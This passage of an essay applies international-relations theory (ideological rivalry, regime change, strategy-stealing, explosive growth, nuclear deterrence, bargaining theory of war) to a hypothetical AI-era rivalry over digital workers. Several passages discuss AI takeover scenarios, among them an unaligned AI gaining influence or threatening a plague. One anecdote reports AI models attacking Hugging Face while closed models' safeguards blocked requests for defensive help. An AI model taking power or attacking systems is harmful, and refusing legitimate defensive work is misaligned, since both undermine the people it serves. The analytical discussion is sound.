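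The political scientist Mark Haas argues that leaders treat ideological distance as a sign of danger. In *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (2012), he writes that leaders fear a rival system's success abroad will inspire people at home to overthrow them. They also tend to assume that a government with opposite beliefs must have hostile intentions, so a clash is coming sooner or later. Weakening the rival's ideology therefore seems to make them safer at home and abroad.

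John Owen, whose book Haas was reviewing, explains that such contests spread because people who share an ideology form networks across borders and are encouraged by each other's victories. This helps explain why revolutions come in waves, as in eastern Europe in the 2000s and the Arab world in 2011. In the rivalry between P and Q, each country's success would give the other government's domestic opponents their best argument. If Q grew rich, companies in P would cite it when they lobbied to lift the ban. If P prospered without the workers, Q's abolitionists would cite P in the same way.

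In Owen's account, ideology dominates foreign policy only when elites in many countries disagree intensely about the best system and their governments are vulnerable to upheaval, or when a war between great powers makes upheaval likelier. People then form camps that cooperate internally and shut others out. At calmer times, ideological opponents often work together. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, likewise finds that vulnerability at home helps determine whether such opponents will join forces against a shared threat. On this view, P and Q would find it easier to cooperate against a rogue AI if neither feared its own dissidents.

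Trying to convert the rival also creates what Haas calls an "ideological security dilemma". P would be safer if Q adopted its values, but every attempt to convert Q makes Q's leaders less safe and more hostile. Even a campaign that would eventually bring peace therefore makes the years before that peace more dangerous.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think the United States and the Soviet Union would have been rivals whatever they believed, because they were the two strongest states left in 1945. In their view, both states used ideology to describe the rivalry in flattering terms.

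Washington's secret operations support the realists. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), compiled the first dataset of all known American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. She argues that the United States chose which governments to attack, and whom to back instead, for reasons of security rather than a preference for democracy. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) write in *Roundtable 13-3*, a discussion of her book, that the operations were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. If the United States had been crusading for democracy, it would probably not have overthrown democracies.

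Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, objected that this explanation gives states little reason to replace a ruler. If the balance of power determines what states do, the new ruler will face the same pressures as the old one. O'Rourke replied that American officials wanted security but were often bad realists about how to get it. They believed that a friendly leader would bring friendly policies, and they were frequently wrong. She can keep the realist account of their motives, but only by accepting that they acted on a belief that it matters who governs.

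A case from before the First World War is similarly ambiguous. Russia had strong military reasons to ally with France, but the tsars delayed for years because they feared the effect of a republican ally on Russian society. Haas takes the delay as evidence that ideology matters, but a realist could point out that the tsars eventually made the alliance anyway. Haas concedes that nobody has worked out how strong the pressures of power must be before they override ideology.

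In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen argues that a government can sincerely believe its system is more just and still gain power by spreading it, and that Americans often overlook how much their promotion of democracy has helped keep the United States dominant. If P persuaded the world to boycott digital labour, it would cripple Q, its main competitor, so Q would have reason to resist even if it never doubted P's sincerity. One way to tell what drives P is to ask whether it would relax if Q gave up digital workers but kept growing just as fast by other means. If P would still feel threatened, settling the moral question would leave most of the rivalry in place.

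### How often states have tried it, and how well it worked

States have imposed their systems on each other for centuries. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, Owen (2002) counted 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which one state used force to change or preserve another's domestic institutions. In his later book, which starts in 1510, he counts more than 200. Catholic and Protestant princes, monarchies, communist states and liberal democracies all did this, mostly to unstable countries of strategic value.

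Most cases of states using force to change how other countries were governed fall in three periods, 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 onwards. Between these periods, great powers fought many wars but seldom over this. Owen finds that such interventions peaked when ideological tension and international insecurity were both high. A great power that needed more influence could get it by installing people who shared its ideology and depended on its help. An AI race could create the same kind of insecurity. It is much harder to guess whether disagreement about digital minds would ever divide countries as deeply as the Reformation or communism did.

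During the Cold War, the United States attempted regime change covertly far more often than openly. O'Rourke counts 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989. The covert attempts put the American-backed side in power 39 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the overt ones, though six cases are too few for a reliable comparison. Operations against existing adversaries did far worse, as the first eighteen failed and the first success came in 1989, in Afghanistan.

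Even governments that the United States had successfully installed were no less likely to get into a military dispute with it over the next ten years than governments it had left alone. Governments that survived an attempt to replace them were considerably more likely to. Targeted countries also suffered more civil wars and mass killings, although unstable countries are more likely to attract intervention. O'Rourke's explanation is that a state's policies depend on more than who leads it. If P helped an abolitionist into office in Q, the new president would still govern an economy full of digital workers and answer to voters who lived off their labor.

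Interfering in elections is cheaper and much more common. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin, 2017) counted 117 American and Soviet or Russian interventions between 1946 and 2000, about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders. The methods included secret campaign money, damaging leaks, and public promises or threats. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 per cent, enough to decide a close race.

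Open interventions worked better than secret ones. Before Yugoslavia's election in 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milošević lost. His main opponent won 51.7 per cent in the first round, and Levin estimates that the two would have been roughly level without American help. That would have given Milošević a chance to steal the election, as he had before. If the pattern holds, P might move more votes in Q by openly offering a trade deal than by running thousands of fake AI personas. Most covert AI campaigns so far have performed poorly, which fits this pattern.

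Electoral intervention also needs local partners. IERES's *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, on Levin's book, describes it as usually an "inside job" that happens only if an important group in the target country wants it. Because the method requires real elections, a democratic P would be exposed to it but an authoritarian Q would not.

*Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the data to 2014, still before generative AI, and found no sign that the effects had changed after the Cold War. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer of O'Rourke's book, expects cheaper technology to produce more attempts at foreign influence but less actual influence, because low costs attract states that aren't committed enough to see an operation through.

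### The case for competing now

Some people in the AI industry argue that democracies should compete hard now because the contest may not last long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he said the outcome would decide whether liberal democracy survives and whether the Chinese Communist Party does.

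Aschenbrenner proposes a milder ending than this suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his plan for when an American victory becomes certain. The United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. So he wants the United States to win the race and then offer China something like a modus vivendi on American terms.

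In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, limit its rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that joined. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would eventually be better off giving up the contest. He thought this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent lead for democracies named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

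Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe. He also supported using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which would be a Cold War policy with new tools. But The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he thought democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He worried especially about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategists. The Decoder also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to hold back its competitors.

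The US government talks more about dominance than about democracy. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance. The plan proposes to export American chips, models and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also treats values as part of the product, calling for leading open models "founded on American values".

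China is also recruiting countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026) says in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. China's open models make the offer believable, because a poor country can run one without anyone's permission. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A government can find China's offer attractive without any interest in Chinese political ideas.

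### Is there really one race?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the rivalry would follow the Cold War pattern. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain if the US government believes that story.

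This evidence concerns the Chinese government more than Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The government could also change its mind, or already be running a programme that outsiders can't see.

More worryingly, the critics claim that talk of a race could start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe, by treating AI as a matter of national security rather than a threat to everyone. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may conclude that they must race too.

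Rendall and colleagues also question what victory would bring. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack first while the United States pulls ahead, and it requires the American government to care about safety once it is winning. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator come to power in the United States, and the coalition formed to defend democracy might then no longer be led by a democracy.

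### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet Union hardly traded with the United States, whereas China grew rich partly by selling to it. Owen notes that authoritarian China has gained enormously from the open world economy that American power supported. The two countries' AI industries are also linked. At the September summit, one of Xi Jinping's main requests was that the United States loosen its chip controls. The head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the Security Council that the company had to use a Chinese open model to fight off a cyberattack by OpenAI's models because safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests for help. Both countries would lose if trade between them broke down, but each can also use that trade to hurt the other.

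Private companies matter much more now than they did in the Cold War. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear arsenals, but companies build the leading AI systems and sometimes have foreign policies of their own. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared international rules, a day after Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If companies can slow down on their own, competition between states isn't the only thing that determines how fast AI develops.

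Speed may be the most important difference. The Americans and Soviets had time to learn from frightening mistakes. They set up a Washington–Moscow hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and fourteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Aschenbrenner thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is right, the contest may be too short for the rivals to learn from their mistakes.

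It is also unclear whether the Chinese or American government now wants to spread its own system. Soviet leaders believed that communism would and should spread everywhere. China's stated policy is to leave other countries' social systems alone, and in 2025 the Trump administration shut down USAID, which had funded a great deal of American democracy promotion. According to Owen's theory, less interest in spreading their systems should make the rivalry less ideological.

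Haas disagrees with Owen, arguing that one insecure government is enough to make a rivalry ideological. A confident state may feel no need to convert anyone, but its success can still terrify a rival government whose citizens might prefer that state's system. Chinese leaders could therefore see American AI as subversive even if the US government had lost interest in Chinese politics, especially when an American company's chief executive talks about degrading autocracies from within.

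P and Q would resemble the Cold War rivals in this respect more than the United States and China do, because P objects to suffering in any country and so wants converts. But the quarrel might not divide the world into the familiar camps, since either democracies or autocracies could be the ones to license digital workers while the others banned them. Countries that disagreed about the workers might also still be allies on everything else, which would make it harder for two closed blocs to form.

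### What the Soviet Union signed at Helsinki

Bargains between rivals can change one of them. In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Accords, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. Soviet leaders had wanted such an agreement for years because it would declare Europe's post-war borders inviolable. In return, Western governments obtained promises to respect human rights, reunite divided families and let information move more freely. The accords were not legally binding, and they included a promise not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. Some Soviet leaders worried about the human rights clauses, but the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

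Citizens in the Soviet bloc began to hold their governments to the Helsinki Accords after Soviet newspapers printed the full text. Many Americans had thought their side conceded eastern Europe in return for empty promises. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations. The next year, Czechoslovak dissidents cited the accords in Charter 77, their appeal for human rights. Because the dissidents were asking their rulers to keep a promise, their demands were harder to dismiss as foreign subversion. Groups in the West took up their reports, and follow-up conferences gave Western diplomats regular chances to raise them.

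For a decade the results looked poor. The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests and exile had forced the Moscow group to disband. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, released Orlov and many other political prisoners, and began to speak of universal human values. The political scientist Daniel Thomas credits the Helsinki accords with an important part in this change. A failing economy, the war in Afghanistan and Gorbachev's own convictions also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the accords added.

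P and Q could try a similar exchange. P would recognise Q's industry as lawful, and Q would promise to publish how it treats its workers and to let its own citizens check. Q might think it was conceding little, as Gromyko did. The promise would be useful to P only if some people in Q already cared about the workers, since the workers might be unable or unwilling to complain. But Q's leaders would know what happened to the Soviet Union and would have better means of control. The Soviet police took six years to silence a small group in Moscow, while a government whose loyal AI could read every message might need only days.

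## Could one state become strong enough to impose its answer?

The Helsinki Accords were a bargain because neither superpower could dictate terms to the other. If AI made P or Q much stronger than its rival, the stronger state could impose its own answer about digital workers on the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor overrule all others. Whether either state could gain one depends on how easily its rival can copy what it does with AI, and on what a weaker state with nuclear weapons can still refuse.

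### Why shares of power might persist

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines a world where people control 99 per cent of resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1 per cent. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, which divides the people into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, so people as a whole keep 99 per cent.

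The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which gives Christiano's essay its title. Under this assumption, for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, an equally rich group of people has a matching strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose holder can decide later how to use them. The term "stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano explains in a comment that the people's AI could use the same methods as its rival to find good plans for itself, so it wouldn't have to watch the rival and imitate it.

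Suppose Q has 60 per cent of the world's resources and P has 40 per cent. If Q's AI works out how to mine asteroids at a profit, P's AI can work it out too, and P keeps the profits from its own mines. The split stays at about 60 to 40, and neither state becomes able to overrule the other. Christiano thought the assumption was most likely to fail because people might not manage to align their AI. P and Q both have obedient AI, so in that respect the assumption should fit them better than the case he had in mind.

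He doesn't believe the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, but still considers it close enough to be a reasonable starting point.

### What a rival cannot copy

One problem is that people care about things other than long-run influence. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends everything on the future, while people spend only a tenth of their resources on it. The AI ends up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence. States also differ in how much they invest. If P and Q have equal incomes, but P invests 20 per cent of its income and Q invests 40 per cent, Q will make two-thirds of all new investment. Christiano suggests that a majority could recover influence lost this way by taxing savers. That could work inside one country, but no government can tax both P and Q.

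Scruples about how to get rich are a bigger problem for P. Its AI may understand Q's economy perfectly, but P has forbidden it to use Q's most profitable method. Christiano accepts that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the essay with Christiano in its comments, raised almost exactly P's case. Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of suffering programs, and that an AI might even choose this method because decent rivals couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that an AI could deliberately choose a method for that reason.

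A reckless state can use methods that a careful one rejects as too dangerous. If Q gained six months by skipping safety tests, P would have to accept the same danger or fall behind. Christiano thinks this advantage matters little, because someone who wants to kill everyone is more likely to cause human extinction than someone who merely takes risks. But most of the risks governments are tempted to take are much smaller than extinction.

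Human fragility gives one side less of an advantage in a conflict between states than in a conflict between people and machines. An AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten to release a plague because it doesn't need living humans. P and Q both have populations to protect, so neither has most of this advantage over the other. Q would regain some of it if its rulers cared little about their citizens and had machines to do the citizens' work.

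Leaders are also vulnerable to persuasion. If P's AI does whatever P's president wants, Q can redirect the AI by changing the president's mind. As a defence, Christiano suggests avoiding conversation except under tightly controlled conditions, though he expects many people to find this too burdensome. An elected president, who has to meet voters and journalists, could hardly do it.

Some values also spread more easily by persuasion than others. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. People with the simple ideology could then gain influence by persuasion in a way their rivals couldn't copy. It isn't clear whether this would favour P or Q. "They can suffer, so stop" is a simple message, but so is "it's only software", and people who accept Q's message can keep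 their cheap goods.

Dai also argued that obedience could be a handicap, because an AI that defers to people will respect their mistakes, while an AI that plans freely for its own goals doesn't have to. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You can see your opponent's position improving, but the only thing you can do about it is hand all your moves to an AI of your own. Christiano replied that an operator's instructions need not be as narrow as "start a car company". The operator can ask for influence that stays under the operator's control and let the AI work out how to get it.

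Since P's and Q's systems are both obedient, any handicap would fall on the government that insisted on understanding and approving each step. A parliament that debated every decision might fall behind a ruler who delegated all of them.

Finally, Dai thought "assumption" was the wrong word, because Christiano was proposing a goal. That goal makes sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want. It might not for P, which could keep its 40 per cent for ever while Q filled the other 60 per cent with workers that P believes are in pain.

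### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a state could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without breaking any international rule. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger.

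AI that could do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn output into more workers. More workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and growth would get faster and faster. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Under this formula, a country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose *k* is 0.001 a year, Q starts with an output of 60 and P with 40, and the two countries neither trade nor copy each other. At first, Q grows at 6 per cent a year and P at 4 per cent.

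| Years | Q's output | P's output | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later, the formula gives Q infinite output, so it can't hold forever. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology, but thinks output could be doubling within weeks before then. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

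Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the present ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

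Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines output in every country falling to a third of its previous level if the United States stopped trading suddenly. But the United States would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. The United States could also cut its trade gradually.

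Davidson is much less sure that a leader could stop others from copying it. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and can take a robot apart to see how it works. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn a lot by, for example, selling AI that shows German workers how to build robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation.

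Leaks might become rarer once AI did most of the research, since fewer people would know anything worth stealing. But the government would still have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might forbid them, as might a group of allies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. He thinks the allies are more likely to do so, since the United States already restricts exports of AI chips.

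Members of a coalition would also have to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure members that nobody was planning this. A moral dispute might therefore help create a dominant bloc. Countries that agreed with P about suffering would have some reason to trust each other and exclude Q.

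A state could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Suppose Q reached 90 per cent of world output because its technology was far ahead. Once technology stopped improving, P would eventually catch up, unless Q had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy. Davidson leaves open whether a state with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of space. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling away.

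### Could a whole country run as one organisation?

Large organisations have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But companies usually stop growing because their employees want different things, so managers have to negotiate with them, monitor them and guard against deception. These costs rise faster than the number of people. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that obedient AI would remove almost all of them. If every worker in a company were an AI that obeyed the chief executive, the company could keep growing. A government might then nationalise its entire economy and put it under copies of one AI that is loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. Dai thinks such a country could outcompete any country unwilling to do the same.

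If all states have similar AI, each could reorganise its economy around copies of one AI, so the advantage would go to the states willing to do it. A democracy would have to give up independent companies, and perhaps much of its politics. This is another strategy that a state's scruples make hard to copy. Dai's argument concerns the losses caused by conflicting aims, but copies of one AI could share an aim and still all make the same mistake, with no competitor left to show that something else works better.

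A single company might outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson calculates that if a company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of machinery after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

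Even an enormous economy might not let one state give orders to another. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would end the protection nuclear weapons provide. Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. To remove this protection, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

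If P wanted to disarm Q, it might begin by using AI to hack the systems that control Q's weapons. Q could respond by keeping those systems physically separate from outside networks. Some orders have to travel by radio, but Q could encrypt them and use printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver held. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. He adds that in such a world, nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's five biggest problems.

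P might also use AI to predict what Q's commanders would do. They could prevent this by tossing a coin in private to choose between plans. No AI, however intelligent, could know the result before the order went out, because it would lack the necessary information.

P could then try to destroy all of Q's weapons, but it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment, with decoys among them. If Q had 200 weapons and P had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, P would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, Q would still have nearly a one in five chance of keeping at least one. P also couldn't know whether the true figure was 99 or 99.9, because it couldn't rehearse the attack on the real targets in the way an AI can repeatedly test software for an air traffic system.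 Fearon thinks this uncertainty would deter almost any leader.

If P built a perfect missile shield instead, Q could smuggle small bombs into P's cities, perhaps hidden in shipments of illegal drugs, or leave them on the seabed near P's ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. If AI let enemies find submarines anywhere in the ocean, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

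Fearon concludes that nuclear weapons have changed serious conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares therefore matters at least as much as strength. This hurts P's chances of closing Q's industry by force. Q would be defending its livelihood and independence, and would probably accept more risk than P would for the sake of foreign workers that may not feel anything.

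Fearon concedes that AI could help a state conquer a country without nuclear weapons, or seize minor territory from one that has them. He also concedes that a state able to disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might have a large advantage for a time. He adds that even a modest improvement in one state's ability to strike first would push its rival to build new weapons, with costs and dangers for both.

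Two other contributors to the collection see a danger even if Fearon is right about the technology. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but accepts that mutual fear could cause one in a crisis.

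Fearon shows that a state would struggle to invade a nuclear-armed rival, but the leading state in Davidson's argument never invades anyone. If P fell to 2 per cent of world output, its nuclear weapons could still keep Q's army out. They would be much less useful for stopping Q from sending its workers into space, because P would have to threaten a nuclear war over asteroids, and Q might not believe the threat.

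### How large are the gaps today?

The United States leads China by only months in model quality but by a wide margin in computing power. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared publicly available models on a common scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

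The open-weight figures measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly, because they leave out any stronger models that companies have kept private. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. The figures do show that anyone can soon download something close to the best public AI, which supports Davidson's doubts about whether a leader could prevent copying.

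A three-month lead looks too small to let one state dominate while AI improves at its present pace. If AI sped up its own development, the same lead could mean a much larger gap in capability. If research went ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, to estimate how much electricity its computers could use. From that and the Huawei chips it probably contains, they estimated that its computing power is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre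 in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about whole countries, but national estimates also show a large gap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Wang estimates roughly seven times. The gap in new supply is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as Huawei's main bottleneck.

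Parrack argues that computing power is America's real advantage and will matter more as AI improves. A country with more of it can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and later more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. China might narrow the gap by pooling its chips while American companies compete. But if America had nine times as much computing power as China and five American companies split it equally, each company would still have almost twice as much as all of China.

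Even so, Davidson's threshold is half of world output, and nine times the chips wouldn't give the United States nine times the output, because AI workers also need factories, energy and raw materials. The chips also wouldn't reveal where China keeps all its nuclear weapons. The lead may not last, either. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, report that China's huge expansion of electricity generation could help it catch up, though cheap power is of limited use without enough good chips.

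*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. It discusses democracies together, perhaps because advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories as well as American designs. For the same reason, a dominant power that emerged from today's lead would probably be a group of countries. Its members would have to agree on an answer about digital minds before they could impose one on anyone else.

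## When would a dispute over values lead to war?

If P expected Q to settle the question of digital workers for everyone, P might attack while it still had a good chance of winning, without waiting to find out whether Q could dominate the world. But wanting incompatible things isn't enough to explain a war, because both sides know beforehand that fighting is a destructive way to settle a dispute.

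### Why a deal usually beats fighting

The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why states fight wars that harm both sides. When a war ends, the two sides have some new division of whatever they were fighting over. Both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and avoid the deaths and destruction. So anyone who wants to explain a war has to say what prevented the agreement.

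Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*. On average, war is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers peace if its share is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than *p* + *b*. Any share in between is better than war for both of them:

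p − a < A's share < p + b

Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

For P and Q, the prize might be control over how many suspect workers anyone may run. If Q had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize's value, both would prefer any deal that gave Q between 50 and 70 per cent of the prize to war.

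Strong moral feeling narrows this range. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so a state that cares more about the stakes has lower costs. If P came to care ten times as much about the workers, and war remained just as destructive, P's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the top of the range would fall from 70 per cent to 61. P and Q could still find a deal, but a smaller mistake could prevent one.

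The model treats each state as a single rational actor, although Fearon accepts that many real leaders misjudge their chances or start wars in which other people bear the harm. AI could help reduce the misjudgements. It could also make war less politically risky for leaders, if machines did the fighting and fewer families lost anyone.

### What each side doesn't know about the other

Both sides may expect to win. If each player in the $100 game is certain of victory, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can give both that much.

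Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds at about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They had repeatedly offered to compromise, but the Russians saw no need to. Japan couldn't simply explain its strengths, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the claims, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

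AI will probably make such mistakes easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is stronger. One side may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has broken into its networks. The intruder can't use this advantage in bargaining without revealing it. If P told Q that it could shut down Q's power grid, Q would look for the weakness and fix it.

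In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems and raises the same measurement problem. That conflict would be harder to avoid in one respect, because people and AI systems may analyse the same information very differently. P and Q, by contrast, would both be human governments and might have similar advisers.

States also hide how much they are willing to suffer for a cause. Any government can announce that it will never tolerate cruelty to digital minds, so Q will discount what P says. Q may pay more attention to what P has given up. P's own ban greatly slows its growth, which is good evidence that P cares about the workers, but not that it would go to war for them.

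Better information can make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives an example from the 1930s. Britain and France made repeated concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and Britain became more willing to fight as it found out. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. P and Q might likewise talk frankly for years and find that neither could accept what the other wanted.

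Wars are hard to predict even when their general causes are clear. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, explaining why one dispute became a war and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Why a declining state might attack first

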